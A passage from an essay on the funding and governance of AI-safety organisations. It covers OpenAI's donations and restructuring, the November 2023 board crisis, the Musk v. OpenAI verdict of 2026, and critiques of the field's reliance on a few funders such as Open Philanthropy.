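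OpenAI's founders announced commitments of $1 billion in 2015, but the nonprofit received only about $130 million in donations. Musk gave $38 million of it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Open Philanthropy promised $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy hoped to use this influence, which was unusual for a donor, to make OpenAI more careful.

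OpenAI could not compete with Google on donations alone. Associated Press' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* quotes a 2018 email from Musk to the other founders: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." At $1 billion a year, all the donations OpenAI ever received would have lasted less than seven weeks. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment, and Microsoft put in an initial $1 billion, as Infobae's *Musk retira demanda contra Apple por ChatGPT, pero sigue contra OpenAI* (2026) reports.

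Microsoft took a risk by investing in OpenAI. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, later testified that most people at Microsoft had been very sceptical of OpenAI's claims. The risk helps explain why charity was not enough, since few donors will give billions to something that may not work. But OpenAI needed billions only because it had decided to build the most capable systems. CHAI had a few million dollars a year to study how machines might defer to people.

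OpenAI tried to keep its independence by limiting investors' profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the limits would belong to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, so on paper OpenAI could take investors' money and still refuse their demands. Most directors were not allowed to own a share in the company.

### Five days in November 2023

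On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. They gave no detailed explanation. Greg Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, resigned the same day.

Nobody seriously disputed the board's right to dismiss Altman. But Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. Sutskever changed his mind and signed the letter. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had agreed to leave the board.

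Toner had reportedly told the company's executives that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. The statement shocked them, but it follows from the Charter, because if a company's duty is to humanity, there must be some circumstances in which humanity would be better off without the company. The directors could not act on this principle because Microsoft could have rebuilt most of OpenAI within weeks.

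The episode is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. A law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety. It also found that the board had the right to remove Altman, but that his conduct had not required it. A board that had a clearer complaint and took the time to explain it might have kept more of the staff on its side, though it would still have had to persuade people who stood to lose a great deal of money.

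### The foundation's stake and powers

In December 2024 OpenAI's directors proposed a change that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. They backed down in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. When the final version took effect in October 2025, the company became a public benefit corporation, which may consider a public purpose as well as its shareholders' profits, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

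The foundation received about 26 per cent of the shares, then worth around $130 billion, and Microsoft about 27 per cent. New investment has since reduced the foundation's share to about 22.5 per cent. At the company's spring 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth roughly $190 billion, making the foundation one of the richest charities in the world.

Whether the foundation gained from this exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes, because investors' profits are no longer limited. Suppose investors could have claimed up to $1 trillion in total under the old system. If the company is worth $852 billion, they might have taken all of it, so the foundation does much better with shares. If OpenAI builds AGI and is worth $5 trillion, the old system would have given the nonprofit $4 trillion, while 22.5 per cent of the shares is worth about $1.1 trillion. The foundation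 also has a right to more shares if the price rises enormously, but it still gave up the most in the situation the founders had designed the limits for, in which AGI would otherwise make a few investors extremely rich.

The foundation still appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model, and the attorneys general required directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. These are stronger legal powers than most charities have over a business, though the old board also had strong legal powers in 2023. Nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the change took effect, so they may be reluctant to use the foundation's powers to stop a product they approved as company directors.

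### Musk v. OpenAI

According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, Musk asked the court for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal, and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. He argued that Altman and Brockman had taken a charity he had helped to fund and used it to make themselves rich. OpenAI replied that Musk had supported plans for a for-profit company and was now trying to damage a competitor to xAI.

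Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). The jury in Oakland heard his remaining claims, that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of evidence and less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

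Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He filed the federal case in August 2024, so the alleged harm had to date from after August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives November 2021 as the cut-off for a third claim, about Microsoft. Musk said he did not understand how far OpenAI had changed until 2023. But OpenAI had created its company and accepted Microsoft's money in 2019, and Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026) explains that the jurors thought he had known enough to sue years earlier.

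They therefore never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. The case also showed that donors may struggle to challenge an organisation that changes gradually, because a court may see little harm in the first small step, and a donor who waits until the change is obvious may be too late to sue. Deadlines for suing still have a purpose, since charities could not plan if past donors could challenge their decisions decades later. But they leave most of the responsibility for enforcing a promise to benefit humanity with attorneys general, who have many charities to watch.

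Musk announced that he would appeal. Other parts of the case were unfinished, which would ordinarily delay an appeal, so on 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, which covers the case up to August, records no ruling on this request and no formal notice of appeal. An appeal by xAI did reach the higher court, but it concerns a different lawsuit, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

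In the unresolved competition claims, Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft kept rivals out by discouraging investors from funding them and by making exclusive deals for technology and computing power. The judge has expressed doubts about this, given the "fierce competition" in AI. OpenAI has made its own claims against Musk. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July she appointed R. David Proctor, a federal judge from Alabama, to help the two sides settle. Musk's companies are also pursuing claims against OpenAI over its deal to put ChatGPT on Apple's devices, although Katz (2026), in *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*, reports that they have resolved their claims against Apple. None of these cases is likely to establish whether a charity may turn itself into a business like OpenAI.

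### Few funders and one milieu

Critics think shared money and shared beliefs limited all these organisations, whatever their legal form. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues made a careful version of this argument in 2024. They studied how people in AI safety recruit through web forums and career advice, make forecasts, publish research and compete for prizes. They argued that these activities reinforce one another, so a community united by effective altruism and concern about existential risk produces much of the evidence for its own beliefs. Its members then take those beliefs into companies, universities and governments.

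Émile Torres, who had found Bostrom's old email, and Timnit Gebru went further the same year. They grouped transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and several related movements under the name "TESCREAL", and traced them to early twentieth-century eugenics. They argued that these ideas drive the race to build AGI, and that talk of safety helps developers avoid responsibility for the harm their products already do. They recommended building systems for specific tasks instead, because engineers can test these properly.

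That email is evidence that some members of the Extropians list found racist claims acceptable or even daring, but it has no bearing on whether a machine would disable its shutdown button. Gebru and Torres also group Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, with Altman, who is trying to build it. Both men came from a culture that took superintelligence seriously long before most people did, but a theory that fits both men's behaviour equally well explains little about why either acts as he does.

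Ahmed and her colleagues' argument is harder to answer, because it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Suppose 50 researchers think AI is the greatest danger to humanity and 50 think pandemics are. A donor who worries about AI pays for 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. In a survey of the researchers he funds, 80 per cent will name AI as the greatest danger, although nobody has changed their mind. A politician who reads the survey will probably think the experts have reached a consensus.

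The same few people also held several positions at once. When Open Philanthropy announced its OpenAI grant, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its own technical advisers. It also disclosed that both men shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER and FLI, led the first large investment in Amodei's company, Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, invested too. *Asterisk*, the magazine that published Ough's history of FHI, also receives money from Open Philanthropy, as it discloses in the article.

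Disclosure is better than secrecy, but it doesn't remove the pressure on people who need grants. When Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published "Democratising Risk" in 2021, Cremer wrote that senior scholars had privately warned them that criticising leading figures in effective altruism might cost them funding. There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy threatened anyone. Even so, such a warning can keep junior researchers quiet, and may have stopped some from publishing, because they can't find out whether it is true without risking their careers.

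The best reply to the donors' critics is that nobody else was offering the money. Sandberg recalls that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a known record and a clear place in one discipline, and FHI began with none of these. If Thiel, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy had waited for ordinary funders to take an interest, the field might have started ten years later. The critics can accept this and still object to how the donors used their position once the field existed.

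The early university centres also had more varied backers than the critics suggest. None of FHI's three main sources up to 2016 was Open Philanthropy, and CFI was built on a grant from an ordinary British research charity. But even then FHI relied on few funders. Economists measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share and adding the results. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the equivalent number of equal suppliers. For FHI's three sources the sum is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44, and 1 ÷ 0.44 is about 2.3, so FHI was about as dependent as an institute with two or three equal funders. For a budget split 90 to 10 between two donors, the equivalent number is only 1.2.

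Relying on one donor is dangerous even if the donor never interferes. In the summer of 2022, FHI's staff were among many people travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning a huge grant programme. His companies collapsed that autumn, and he went to prison for fraud. People who had planned around his money lost it, and his disgrace also damaged the reputations of groups he had supported.

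Sandberg concluded from FHI's history that long-term funding with few restrictions is worth more than a large sum. A donor following this advice could promise a centre ten years of support and let people outside the movement choose some of the projects. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI was a step towards this, although Open Philanthropy still made the final funding decision.
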